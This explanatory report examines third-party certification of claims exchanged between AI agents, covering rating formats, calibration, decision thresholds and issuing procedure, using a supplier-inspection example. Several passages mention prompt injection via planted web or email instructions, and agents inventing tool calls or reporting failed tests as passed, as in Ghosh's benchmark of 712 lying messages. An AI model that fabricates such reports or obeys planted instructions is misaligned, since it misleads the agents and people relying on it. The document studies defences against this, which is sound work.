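# Third-party certificates of reliability for information passed between AI agents

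## What it means to certify information, and who takes part

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks such as searching the web, writing code or buying goods. Agents increasingly work in teams and pass information to one another. For example, one collects facts, another summarizes them, and a third acts on the summary. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardizes messages between agents, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how a model connects to tools and data. Ghosh (2026) points out that neither protocol gives the receiver a way to check the sender's account of what it did. Ghosh's paper, *PCM*, proposes a protocol for messages that carry their own evidence.

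In certification, a third party examines a claim, its source or the process behind it, and attaches a rating that later agents can read before they act. Auditors do something similar for company accounts, and testing laboratories do it for electrical goods. Certification among AI agents exists mostly as proposals and prototypes.

### The parties and a running example

Suppose a manufacturer uses a purchasing agent to choose suppliers. A research agent reports that a supplier's plant passed its safety inspection. A summarising agent shortens the report, other agents copy the summary into a supplier profile, and the purchasing agent receives only the statement that the plant passed.

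That line is a claim, a single statement that can be true or false and that one agent passes to another. The research agent is its producer because it made the claim first. The purchasing agent is the relying agent because it receives the claim and has to decide what to do with it. The agents in between form a chain, and each step from one agent to the next is a hop. The certifier is outside the chain. It might compare the report with the safety inspectorate's register and then issue a certificate, a signed record that ties a rating to this claim. The rating can be a plain pass, a grade or a probability.

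Three illustrative figures describe how well the certifier does its work.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the reports submitted to the certifier that are true | π | 70% |
| True acceptance rate: probability that the certifier certifies a true report | t | 90% |
| False acceptance rate: probability that the certifier certifies a false report | f | 10% |

The two acceptance rates refer to different groups of reports, so they need not add up to 100%, although they do in this example. A careless certifier that approved almost everything would have both a high t and a high f.

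### Why the receiving agent depends on others

The purchasing agent has never seen the plant and may have no access to the inspectorate's files. People are in the same position for most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considered a person A who has evidence for a proposition, and a person B who has none but has good reasons to think that A carried out the inquiry needed to get it. Hardwig argued that B's belief in the proposition is rational, even if B could not understand A's evidence on seeing it. Otherwise we would have to call most beliefs in any complex society irrational, and more irrational the more that society knows.

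On this account, B's reasons add nothing to the case for the proposition, which is exactly as strong as A's evidence made it. Five agents that repeat the inspection result to one another therefore lend it no extra support. A series of appeals to authority also has to end with someone who has the evidence, so if the research agent made the result up, there is no evidence for it anywhere in the chain.

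B might try to check on A, but a layperson usually can't do this alone, so B asks another expert, C, whether A is any good. This adds a link to Hardwig's chain, since B now relies on C's judgement of A, and only A has looked into the matter itself. C is in effect a certifier. Hardwig was clear that consulting C refines B's dependence but doesn't end it. The same is true of a certificate, which doesn't settle who vouches for the certifier.

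One can object that a trustworthy expert's word is evidence. Hardwig granted that the dispute depends on what counts as evidence, and for certificates the objection is partly right. How much a certificate adds depends on what the relying agent already knows. The certifier in the example is nine times as likely to approve a true report as a false one, so a purchasing agent with nothing better to go on should become more confident when it sees a certificate. But someone who already has the inspector's file, and knows that the certifier looked only at that file, learns little from the certificate.

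Ghosh gives several reasons why language models make the dependence riskier than it is among people. An attacker can steer what an agent reports by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Models also sometimes report the results of tool calls that never happened. And once an agent accepts a false claim, every agent further down the chain may build on it.

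Sometimes the receiver can check information itself, without a certifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions an agent that receives code from another agent of unknown quality and can run software to verify that the code is correct. A purchasing agent has no comparable way to check a safety inspection in another country.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, make the corresponding argument about computer systems. They start from computational reliabilism, a theory by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek. On this theory, a person may justifiably believe the output of a system whose workings nobody can fully follow if the system tends to produce true results and the person can give reasons for thinking so. Durán and Formanek say these reasons come from verification and validation, robustness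 tests, the system's history of success and failure, and expert knowledge. Schmidt and Blatt observe that ordinary users lack the technical background to assess a system in these ways and can't easily tell good experts from bad ones. They conclude that certification is the most important resource that most users, and most people affected by a system, have for judging its reliability. Certifiers are institutions that apply acknowledged standards while other experts watch them.

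One example is a police officer who uses a rescue robot to map radiation. The map currently shows only radiation from solid objects, and an officer who does not know this will misread it in a contaminated laboratory. People who work closely with the developers and users may be able to judge the system themselves. Nearly everyone else needs a certifier, who needs a description of the system's main components, the problems its developers foresee and the precautions they have taken.

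Schmidt and Blatt write about human believers, and they doubt that present language models have beliefs in the full sense. Their argument still seems to apply to a purchasing agent, because it depends on not having access to how a result was produced, and software can lack that access too. They think trust in certifiers is reasonable where free speech allows people to expose misconduct. This safeguard is harder to apply to agents that exchange messages in bulk, because they have no public to expose misconduct unless someone creates one.

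### Four things a certificate can vouch for

A certificate can provide assurance about who sent a message, whether anyone altered it, how competent the sending agent is, or how reliable the claim is. Much of the existing technology supplies a kind of assurance other than the one the purchasing agent needs most.

Digital signatures let a recipient check who sent a message. The sender signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An issuer can also sign statements about an agent, called verifiable credentials. *AgentDID* (2026) describes a scheme in which the agent requests a credential, the issuer signs it, the agent presents it with a fresh challenge from the other party, and that party verifies it. Verification returns "true" or "false", but "true" means only that the issuer's signature is valid and the credential is intact.

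Ghosh's benchmark contains 926 messages from runs in which software actually executed tests, fetched pages and wrote files. Of these messages, 712 are lies, including invented events and failed tests reported as passes. A receiver that checked only the message signature accepted 643 of the 712 lies, or 90%. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark and chose how many lies of each type to include, so the figure does not estimate how often signed messages mislead in practice. An agent can sign a lie, so a valid signature on "the plant passed" lets the purchasing agent identify who to blame if the claim proves false, but does not show that the claim is true.

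The same signature reveals whether anyone altered the information after it was signed. *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026) separates this check from interpreting a credential and deciding whether to accept it. Everyone who runs the check on the same data with the same key gets the same answer, whatever the content means.

The failures of Ghosh's own protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), illustrate the limit. PCM requires a claim to come with records from a log that the sending agent cannot write to. It accepted only 10 of the 712 lies, and in all 10 the records were genuine and unaltered. In five, the sender cited software tests that had passed, but the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that a later version had replaced. PCM's claims assert that an event happened,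 but they don't address whether anything has since undone it.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that agents publish a structured statement of their abilities, so that others can judge whether a sender is competent. Today an agent might simply advertise that it summarises indemnification clauses (contract terms under which one party covers another's losses). Under the proposal, it would publish a reliability of about 0.91 on a named benchmark, along with the benchmark's size and date. It would also disclose its software version and that its accuracy falls on texts longer than roughly 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The statement would expire after thirty days.

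This is far more useful than a bare advertisement. Yet even if every figure in it is right and new work resembles the benchmark, about nine summaries in a hundred will be wrong, and the relying agent can't tell which ones. Hardwig made the same point about people, arguing that an expert is less likely to be mistaken than a layperson but can still be wrong. *Knowledization* (2026), a framework for assessing individual claims, therefore treats the state of a claim separately from the competence of a system, so a change in one does not establish a change in the other.

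Proof of which program an agent runs is even weaker. ERC-8004, a recent standard for agents that deal with each other without a central intermediary, supports attestation that ties an agent to a fingerprint of its code. *πCreds* (2026) notes that someone must still show that the code is safe, which is hard when the owner keeps it secret.

To certify that a claim is reliable, the certifier has to look into the inspection itself, checking whether the inspectorate has a record of it, which plant it concerned, and when it took place. The certifier can still be wrong, and the one in the example lets through one false report in ten. A record of careful handling can't replace this work. *Grading the Narrators* (2026), a framework for recording the history of individual claims in multi-agent systems, evaluates the quality of transmission separately from that of the content. A trustworthy chain can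 deliver a wrong claim, and delivering a correct claim doesn't make an unreliable chain reliable.

The other assurances are still needed. Without a signature, anyone could forge the certifier's approval, and without protection against alteration, an agent could attach that approval to a different claim. When nobody has examined a claim, the sender's competence may be the best available guide to its reliability.

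### What has been proposed

The Google DeepMind paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes infrastructure in which agents carry secure credentials. These might identify the owner or developer, the model version and the main training data. Signed provenance chains would record who created a piece of content and with what technology. When one agent queries another, a log would record the exact query and the asking agent's credentials and purpose. The reply would include a signature and a short account of its sources and how the answering agent weighted them. If two trustworthy agents gave conflicting information, a "verifier" agent could read both logs and adjudicate, and its reasoning would also be logged.

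The verifier agent comes close to a certifier of claims, but it acts only when there is a dispute. If no agent contradicts the report about the plant, it reaches the purchasing agent unexamined. Marchal and colleagues propose these elements as a design and do not test them. They also warn that records of authorship could be used for surveillance, and that logging on this scale would be hard.

Chan and colleagues use "certification" to mean tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates about an agent, or about the particular copy of it that one user runs. A certificate could cover the tools the agent can reach, its capabilities, how much autonomy it has, and whether it deletes sensitive information after use. The other party would also need to confirm that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. They caution that some properties may be impossible to verify, in which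 case certificates would create false security, and that certifiers may be incompetent or captured by those they certify. All their examples describe agents rather than the information agents pass on, such as whether a plant passed an inspection.

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, comes closer to certifying the claim itself, although mainly for human readers. One sketch, reliability tracking, would rate public figures and organisations on their past statements. Software would collect the statements, sort a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises, have a language model score each against sources or later events, and combine the scores into a rating for each type. These ratings would certify a source's competence, or perhaps its honesty. Forethought reports that early prototypes exist and guesses that assessing one track record would cost between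 a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

Forethought's other relevant sketch, provenance tracing, would split documents into single claims, follow each claim back through its citations, and give every link in the chain a reliability score. It would check for sources that cite each other in circles and give little trust to AI output that names no sources. This is much closer to a claim-level rating, but also further from being built. Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier, but it expects errors to accumulate when language models assess the output of other language models. It also thinks the system makes most sense at large scale, which makes it hard to start.

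PCM is the most developed of these efforts, with working software and two separately written verifiers that agreed on all 926 messages. It marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. But it handles only four types of claim: that tests passed, that an agent reached a certain web host, that it wrote a file, and that a person approved an action. In the supplier example, PCM could prove that the research agent contacted the inspectorate's website, but not that the plant passed its inspection.

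None of these papers reports a service that certifies individual claims between agents at scale. A commercial service could exist without a paper describing it, but there is little sign of one in the protocols now in use. Ghosh modelled the checks that six of these protocols let a receiver make, working from their specifications without running their software. Each model accepted between 504 and 712 of the 712 false claims tested. The two payment schemes, AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, caught false claims of authority because they carry signed records of what a customer authorised. They carry no evidence about whether a test passed or an agent reached a host, which is the kind of fact the purchasing agent needs for its decision.

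## What a reliability rating says and how the receiving agent uses it

The purchasing agent has received the statement that the supplier's plant passed its safety inspection, and a certificate with it. The certificate's rating might be one word or several numbers, and the form of the rating limits what the agent can work out from it.

### Five forms a rating can take

| Form of rating | The supplier claim in that form |
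|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Pass |
| Ordered grade | "Probably true", the second of five grades |
| Probability | 0.955 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 |
| Subjective-logic opinion | Belief 0.67, disbelief 0.17, uncertainty 0.17, base rate 0.70 |

When a certificate gives only a pass, the certifier has already decided how much doubt is acceptable. A company ordering paper clips and a company ordering brake parts get the same rating, although the buyer of brake parts needs to be much surer.

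Grades give more detail because they rank claims. But they don't measure how much more likely a "probably true" claim is to be true than a "possibly true" one, so an agent can't use them to calculate expected financial gains or losses.

A probability can go straight into a calculation, but it mixes what the certifier found in the inspectorate's register with an assumption about the share of such reports that are true. The certifier in the running example gets 0.955 because it starts from a base rate of 70%. If the purchasing agent knows that only half the reports from this region are true, 0.955 is too high, and the agent can't correct it unless the certificate also states the base rate.

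A likelihood ratio is the true acceptance rate divided by the false acceptance rate, here 9. The relying agent multiplies its own prior odds by this ratio, so odds of 7 to 3 become 21 to 1, which is the 0.955 above, and even odds become 9 to 1, or 0.90. Because the ratio doesn't include a base rate, the same certificate can serve agents that face different base rates. But an agent with no idea of its base rate can't turn the ratio into a probability.

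Subjective logic, a method that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, uses four numbers. Belief is the weight of evidence for the claim, disbelief is the weight against it, and uncertainty is the weight that the evidence leaves uncommitted. These three add up to 1. The base rate is the probability one would give before seeing any evidence. The overall probability is

belief + (base rate × uncertainty).

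One common way to get the numbers is to count past cases. With r favourable and s unfavourable cases, belief is r/(r+s+2), disbelief is s/(r+s+2) and uncertainty is 2/(r+s+2). The 2 is a convention that gives the base rate as much weight as two observations. Suppose the certifier can't find this inspection in the register, but has checked ten earlier reports from the research agent and found eight of them true. Belief is then 8/12, and disbelief and uncertainty are 2/12 each. With a base rate of 0.70, the probability comes to 0.78. The rating shows the purchasing agent how much evidence there was, but not what it was. Counting also suits a track record better than a single check of a register.

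### Not knowing and distrusting

Certifiers will often be unable to check a claim, so they need a separate verdict for such cases. Suppose a certifier receives 100 inspection reports, of which 70 are true, and 40 come from countries whose inspectorates publish no register. Assume that true reports are equally common in both groups and that the certifier makes no mistakes when there is a register. It passes 42 reports, fails 18 and can't check the other 40.

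If the certifier fails those 40, then 28 of the 58 reports it fails are true, and suppliers lose orders because of the country they are in. If it passes them, 12 of the 82 reports it passes are false. If it marks them "unverifiable", every pass and fail is still correct, and the purchasing agent knows which reports it has to investigate another way. The "unproven" mark in Ghosh's protocol is one such verdict.

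The same distinction applies to ratings of agents. In *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh (2002) argued that having no reputation is different from having a bad one. They used Dempster-Shafer theory, in which an agent divides a total weight of 1 between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "either". In one example, the weights are 0.8, 0 and 0.2, and the 0.2 doesn't count against the agent being rated. A stranger gets 0, 0 and 1. Yu and Singh objected that a Bayesian would have to give a stranger equal probabilities of being trustworthy and untrustworthy, which makes it look like an agent known to behave well half the time.

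A Bayesian can reply by tracking how much evidence lies behind the probability, as the counts in subjective logic do. With a base rate of 0.70, a producer with no record gets a probability of 0.70, and so does a producer with 70 true reports out of 100. If the certifier then checks one report from each and finds both true, the newcomer rises to 0.80 and the established producer only to 0.703, so checking is worth more when the producer is unknown.

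Yu and Singh's method of setting the weights loses part of this advantage. An agent scores another agent's recent responses from 0 to 1 and sets an upper and a lower threshold. The share of responses above the upper threshold becomes the weight for trust, the share below the lower threshold becomes the weight against, and the rest goes to "either". An agent with ten mediocre responses therefore gets the same rating as a stranger. The shares also ignore the number of responses, so an agent whose only response was good gets the full weight on "trustworthy".

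Some recent systems still use a single number. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies repeated negotiations between language models. In one version, each agent scores how far it could trust each of the others in the latest round, using 0.5 when it has no clear evidence, and then takes a weighted average of this and its earlier score. If the earlier score had a weight of 0.8 and the new one 0.2, a counterpart rated 0.9 would fall to 0.82 after a round with no clear evidence.

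A cautious buyer may still decide to trust strangers as little as known liars. *Trust via Reputation of Conviction* (Iyengar, 2026) takes this approach, treating trust in a claim as minimal if nobody has established how likely its source is to be right about it. This policy is reasonable for some buyers, but they can only decide whether to adopt it if the certifier reports that a source's reliability is unknown separately from reporting that it is low.

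### How sure the agent has to be before it acts

The purchasing agent also needs to know how high a probability is high enough. Let b be the gain from acting on a true claim, c the loss from acting on a false one, and p the probability that the claim is true. If the agent gains and loses nothing by not acting, then acting is worth, on average,

p × b − (1 − p) × c.

This is positive when p × (b + c) is greater than c, so the agent should act when

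p > c / (b + c).

Suppose the cheaper supplier saves the manufacturer $2,000, and an unsafe plant would cost it $40,000. The threshold is 40,000/42,000, or about 0.952. If the saving were $10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.80.

At 0.955, the certified claim is just above the threshold, and buying is worth about 0.09 on average. A small mistake in the certifier's error rates would eliminate that gain.

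Often the agent can also check for itself. If its own inspection costs 1 and settles the question, the agent pays 1, buys only if the plant is safe, and earns 2p − 1 on average. At a probability of 0.955 that is about 0.91, ten times as much as buying on the certificate alone. With these figures, checking is better than buying at once until the probability reaches 0.975. A certificate can therefore raise the probability above the threshold for acting and still leave the agent better off checking.

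### Grading the source and the content separately

Intelligence services have long rated the source and the content of a report separately. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO adopted, uses a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the content's credibility.

| Source | Meaning | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
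| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's track record. A 2003 NATO standard, as Dragos transcribes it, reserves A for a "tried and trusted" source and gives B to one that has been successful before but still leaves some doubt. The number depends on how well the content fits with everything else that is known. F means there is no basis for judging the source, and 6 means there is no basis for judging the content. If the research agent is usually reliable but there is nothing to compare its report with, its claim about the supplier is rated B6. Once the certifier finds the inspection in the register, the rating becomes B1.

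Software that collects reports of cyber attacks already uses ratings of this type. OpenCTI, one such platform, records the reliability of a source separately from confidence in a piece of information. EclecticIQ's *About source reliability* describes a similar product that stores the source grade in a data field that other programs can read. The product treats each incoming feed as a single source, so the feed's best and worst items start with the same source grade.

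The second axis is useful only if raters judge it independently of the first. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested whether 37 US Army captains who had nearly finished an intelligence course did so. They could consult the army manual, which told them to treat the scales as independent. In one task, Samet gave them a report's rating on one scale and asked how likely each rating on the other was. Ten officers answered as if the scales were independent. The other 27 expected the two ratings to match, so that a report from a C source would most likely be rated 3.

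Raters in the field had behaved similarly. Samet cites a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of an army exercise in which 87% of ratings had the same position on both scales, such as A1 or C3. B2 alone made up 74% of ratings, so the ratings did little to distinguish one report from another.

Reliable sources tend to send true reports, so the letter and number grades would be correlated even if raters judged each one carefully and separately. But if raters derive the number from the letter, a reader who counts both counts the same evidence twice. Raters probably did this to some extent, since 24 of Samet's 37 officers said they couldn't truly make the two judgements independently.

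Samet also asked the officers how likely an event was if a report of it had a particular rating. These are the averages for some of the 25 combinations:

| Rating | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 |
| B1 | 0.92 |
| E1 | 0.75 |
| A5 | 0.38 |
| E5 | 0.14 |

The content rating affected the officers' judgments more than the source rating. Going from 1 to 5 for content lowered the probability by 0.61 on average, while going from A to E for the source lowered it by only 0.28. The officers agreed closely on the order of the grades, with an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of officers' rankings. They agreed much less on what the grades meant as numbers. For "fairly reliable" on its own, their answers ranged from 0.40 to 0.80.

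The officers' readings of A1, the highest grade, ranged from 0.88 to 1.00. With a threshold of 0.952, an agent that used the lowest reading would refuse the supplier, and one that used the highest would buy. The average reading for every other combination was below the threshold.

Samet suggested replacing the two grades with one number for the likelihood that a report is true, based on all the information available, including the source's record. This would suit the threshold rule. There is still a case for recording the source separately. If someone discovers that an attacker has taken over the research agent, every claim that rests on its good record needs a new rating, but the entry in the inspectorate's register is unaffected.

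### Whether the numbers match the facts

When a rating is a number, the receiving agent doesn't have to guess how probable a word like "likely" is meant to be. But the number is useful only if the certifier is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, about nine in ten of the claims that a calibrated certifier rates at 0.9 are true.

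A certifier can be calibrated and still be of little use. If 70% of reports are true, it could rate every report at 0.7 without looking at any of them. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalizes this as well as poor calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect score is 0, and a certifier that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

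Exaggerating worsens a certifier's expected score. If the certifier believes the probability is p but states q, its expected score is p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

Three imaginary certifiers rate the same twenty reports, fourteen of which are true. The last column shows the results for a purchasing agent that takes the ratings at face value and buys whenever a rating exceeds 0.952.

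| Certifier | Ratings | Brier score | Buyer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 for all twenty (14 true) | 0.210 | Buys nothing: 0 |
| Y | 0.90 for ten (9 true), 0.50 for ten (5 true) | 0.170 | Buys nothing: 0 |
| Z | 0.99 for ten (9 true), 0.50 for ten (5 true) | 0.174 | Buys ten times: 18 − 40 = −22 |

X and Y are calibrated. Z sorts the reports exactly as Y does but overstates its confidence in the better group. Z's Brier score is almost as good as Y's and clearly better than X's, yet only Z costs the buyer money. The Brier score averages over all of a certifier's errors, while this buyer is vulnerable to errors in one narrow range. The buyer should therefore ask for the certifier's record on claims rated above 0.95.

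A certifier's track record takes time to build. A certifier that is right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of getting ten claims in a row right, but one that is right 95% of the time still has a 60% chance. Someone also has to find out eventually whether each claim was true.

### What a rating covers, and for how long

A source's good record on safety inspections doesn't show how well it judges company finances. *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) accounts for this by formally modeling trust in a source as trust in its ability to tell particular situations apart. The receiver works out which distinctions the source can make well and may then accept only part of a message. For example, if a safety inspectorate reports that a plant is safe and that its owner is solvent, the purchasing agent could accept the statement about safety and ignore the one about solvency.

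An average can mislead even within one field. Iyengar points out that a source may do well overall and still be systematically unreliable on specific claims. The research agent might be right about nearly all plants but always confuse two with similar names. Narrower categories would reveal this, but each would contain fewer past cases, so its rating would be less certain.

A claim has to be complete enough to rate. Iyengar's example is "this is an improvement", which means nothing unless the reader knows what "this" refers to. "The plant passed" has the same problem. A certifier can rate it only after adding which plant, which inspection and which date, and the rating applies only to that fuller statement.

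Ratings also go out of date. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) argues that agents have to keep updating their trust in others because the others may change their behaviour and because evidence about them arrives gradually. An AI agent can change suddenly if its operator switches to a different model, and its record with the old model may then be a poor guide. Circumstances can also change, as when a plant that passed inspection in March has a fire in June.

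### Rating how stable a recommendation is

Agents also pass on statements that nobody can look up. For example, which supplier is better depends on what the buyer needs, and there may be no correct answer to compare a recommendation with. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a rating for such cases. Epistemic warrant is the range of circumstances in which a recommendation is supported. Vardi and Sedoc estimate it by asking a language model many variations of a question and recording whether its choice changes.

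Applied to a choice between two suppliers, their procedure would have four steps:

1. Ask the identical question again, ten times.
2. Ask it in a way that should make no difference, for example with the suppliers in reverse order, or by asking which is worse.
3. Ask about narrower cases, such as small or urgent orders.
4. Ask about wider or related cases, such as purchases for the company's other factories.

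A recommendation that changes in step 1 or 2 gets "No Warrant". One that first changes in step 3 gets "Conditional Warrant", one that changes only in step 4 gets "Basic Warrant", and one that never changes gets "Strong Warrant". Good results in a later step can't make up for a failure in an earlier one.

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions with seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol got "No Warrant" on 25 questions and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on 81. They also asked people the same questions and collected about 21 answers to each. People tended to agree more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models, and too weak to be statistically significant for Llama 3.1 8B.

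The rating also differs from a model's own statement of confidence. Vardi and Sedoc asked models whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Two models gave their confidence as 100%, then changed their answers when the question was repeated or reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its confidence as only 45% when asked whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its answer stayed the same in every variation.

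Passing all four steps doesn't show that a recommendation is correct. A model that misreads the inspection report the same way every time would pass them all. There is some evidence that stability and correctness go together. In a second set of 40 questions, experts had picked a preferred answer to 30, and every model answer to those 30 that was rated above "No Warrant" matched the experts' choice. But the assigned category matched the one the experts intended in only 30% to 60% of the 40 questions, depending on the model. Vardi and Sedoc point out that nobody can test every variation, and that the untested ones can only make the rating too generous.

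A certifier should check whether the plant passed, since that is a question of fact. Warrant is better suited to the purchasing agent's later recommendation.

### Do models and people take notice of ratings?

A rating makes a difference only if the relying agent uses it. *TrustTrade* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a tendency in language models called uniform trust, in which trading agents treat whatever they retrieve as factual and every source as equally informative. An agent with this tendency would read an A1 report and an E5 report the same way.

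Li and colleagues' evidence is indirect. They ran agents built on GPT-4o-mini in simulated trading of three US shares in the first quarter of 2024. In the simplest version, an agent that saw only market data returned 33.1%, and its largest fall from a peak was 9.1%. When it also saw company accounts, news and measures of public sentiment, it earned less and had larger falls. They also had 19 students and faculty members from Harvard trade in a similar simulation. The participants spent more time on accounts and market data than on news and sentiment, and gave the former more weight.

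Uniform trust would explain these results, but extra material might also confuse a model that does distinguish between sources, and three shares over one quarter are a small sample. Most importantly, the agents saw no reliability ratings, so the experiment can't show whether they would have ignored them. A direct test would give a model the same claim with a high rating, a low rating and no rating, and compare its decisions.

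In Li and colleagues' remedy, several models collect information separately and the system gives more weight to whatever they agree on, without using third-party ratings. A designer who has certificates could also avoid relying on the model's judgement by having ordinary software compare each claim's rating with the threshold and hold back any claim that falls short.

More direct evidence comes from a study of people. The company NewsGuard rates the reliability of news websites and shows its ratings next to links in the user's browser. *News Credibility Labels Have Limited Average Effects on News Diet Quality and Fail to Reduce Misperceptions* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized field experiment on these ratings, with surveys of 3,337 people and browsing data from 968 of them. After three weeks, the experiment detected no average change in how much news people read from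 low-quality sites. The ratings also didn't reduce belief in common false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. There were signs of improvement among the people who had read the most misinformation.

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabeled items. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) put warnings on only some false headlines. In an experiment with 5,271 people, readers who saw these warnings found the unmarked headlines more accurate than did readers who saw no warnings. A further experiment with 1,568 people found the same pattern in which headlines they would consider sharing. The effect disappeared when some true headlines had a label confirming them.

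These results are about people, and language models may behave differently, but the readers' inference is partly sound no matter who makes it. Suppose 70 out of 100 claims are true, and a checker examines a random fifth of them and marks the false ones it finds. It marks about six, so 70 of the remaining 94 are true, or 74%. A reader who knows how few claims the checker examined should be slightly more confident in an unmarked claim, but one who assumes it examined everything will take all 94 to be true.

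## How a certificate is issued

Suppose the research agent's report contains this sentence: "The supplier's northern plant passed its March safety inspection, subject to a fire-door repair, and has had no serious accident since 2023." A certifier has to turn the sentence into checkable claims, check them, and sign the results.

### From report to certificate

Certification starts when someone submits a report to the certifier, which stores a fixed copy of the text, the producer's identity and any sources the producer cites. If the producer decides what to submit, it may hold back reports it has doubts about.

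The certifier then splits the text into single claims. The sentence above contains three: the plant passed in March, the pass depended on a repair, and there has been no serious accident since 2023. If a careless split drops the condition and leaves only "the plant passed", the certifier will approve something the inspector never found, even if every later step is done correctly. FActScore, a method from 2023, split biographies written by language models into short facts, checked them against Wikipedia and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. A certifier needs the verdict on each claim as well as the share, because a buyer may care about the inspection and not the accident record.

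For each claim, the certifier gathers evidence and keeps a dated copy of it. In this example, it searches the inspectorate's register. It may retrieve the wrong entry, such as one for the supplier's other plant or one from last year. It may also count a press release and a news article copied from it as two independent sources. If the certifier is a language model, a page it reads may contain planted instructions.

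Next, the certifier checks the claim against the evidence and judges it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The certifier can easily mistake evidence on the right topic for evidence that establishes the claim. For example, a register entry that records an inspection in March but not its result doesn't show that the plant passed. The accident claim will probably be unverifiable, because a register of inspections wouldn't normally list accidents.

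The certifier then converts its verdict into a rating, using its past performance on similar claims. If it has approved 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones, a verdict of "supported" has a likelihood ratio of 9. This rating can mislead if the past claims aren't similar enough to the new one. For example, error rates from a country that updates its register daily are a poor guide to claims about a country that updates its register twice a year.

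The certifier now puts the claim, the rating and the other details into one record and signs it, so that any later change can be detected. The signature is just as valid if the record has the wrong plant number, and anyone who steals the certifier's private key can sign whatever they like.

Finally, the certifier publishes the certificate by sending it back with the claim, entering it in a registry, or both. If the certifier sends results only to the producer, the producer can discard the bad ones, and the purchasing agent then can't tell a report that failed from one that nobody submitted.

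### Three bases for a rating

The procedure above checks a claim against evidence. A certifier can also repeat the computation behind a claim or rely on the producer's track record.

| Basis | Cost | Speed | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking against evidence | Searching and reading for every claim | Fast if there is an online record, slow if someone has to visit | Facts that an independent body has recorded |
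| Repeating the computation | Roughly the cost of the original work | Roughly as long as the original work, plus any time for disputes | Calculations and software tests with fixed inputs |
| Track record | High to build up, then very low per claim | Almost immediate | Frequent claims of one kind from a stable producer |

If the research agent reports that 4% of the supplier's deliveries were late, a certifier can run the calculation again if it has exactly the same material, including the delivery records. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) has the agent supply a hash that covers everything needed to re-run the job, including the input and the output. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Re-running the job will expose a wrong formula but not a false delivery record. A language model may also give a different answer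 the second time even if the agent was honest, so the certifier has to decide how much difference to allow.

Some designs save money by repeating only the disputed part of a computation. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer describes a system in which any observer can challenge a posted result. The two sides narrow down where their runs diverge until a single step remains, which takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. The system checks that step, and the loser forfeits a deposit. The saving depends on observers being willing to redo the work and look for errors.

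A track record exists before the claim arrives, so consulting it takes very little effort. But it gives the same rating to every claim of the same kind from the same producer.

A buyer can use different bases for different purchases. De Rossi and colleagues suggest matching the strength of the check to the stakes, which are low for a pizza order and high for a medical diagnosis. The producer's record may be enough for paper clips, while an order for brake parts justifies searching the register.

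### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The false acceptance rate matters most to a relying agent, because it determines how many false claims get a certificate. In Ghosh's benchmark, the rate was 90% for checking only the signature and 1.4% for Ghosh's own protocol, which compares claims with logs.

The 1.4% rate is for claims such as "the tests passed", where a log can hold nearly decisive evidence. Comparing an inspection report with a foreign register is harder, because the language model has to translate, match names and interpret conditions. A real certifier therefore can't assume the same rate for the supplier's plant and would have to measure its rates on inspection reports.

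Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor substitute. Suppose three checkers each judge 700 true reports and 300 false ones, and each gets 900 of the 1,000 right.

| Checker | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | False reports approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.33 | 100 | 3 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 30 | 9 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.03 | 9 | 29 |

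All three are 90% accurate, but A approves eleven times as many false reports as C. A program that approved everything would be 70% accurate on the same reports.

Measuring a low false acceptance rate takes many claims that are known to be false. If a checker accepts none of 300 false claims, its true rate could still be about 1%. Testers may have to invent false claims to get enough, as Ghosh did. Invented errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

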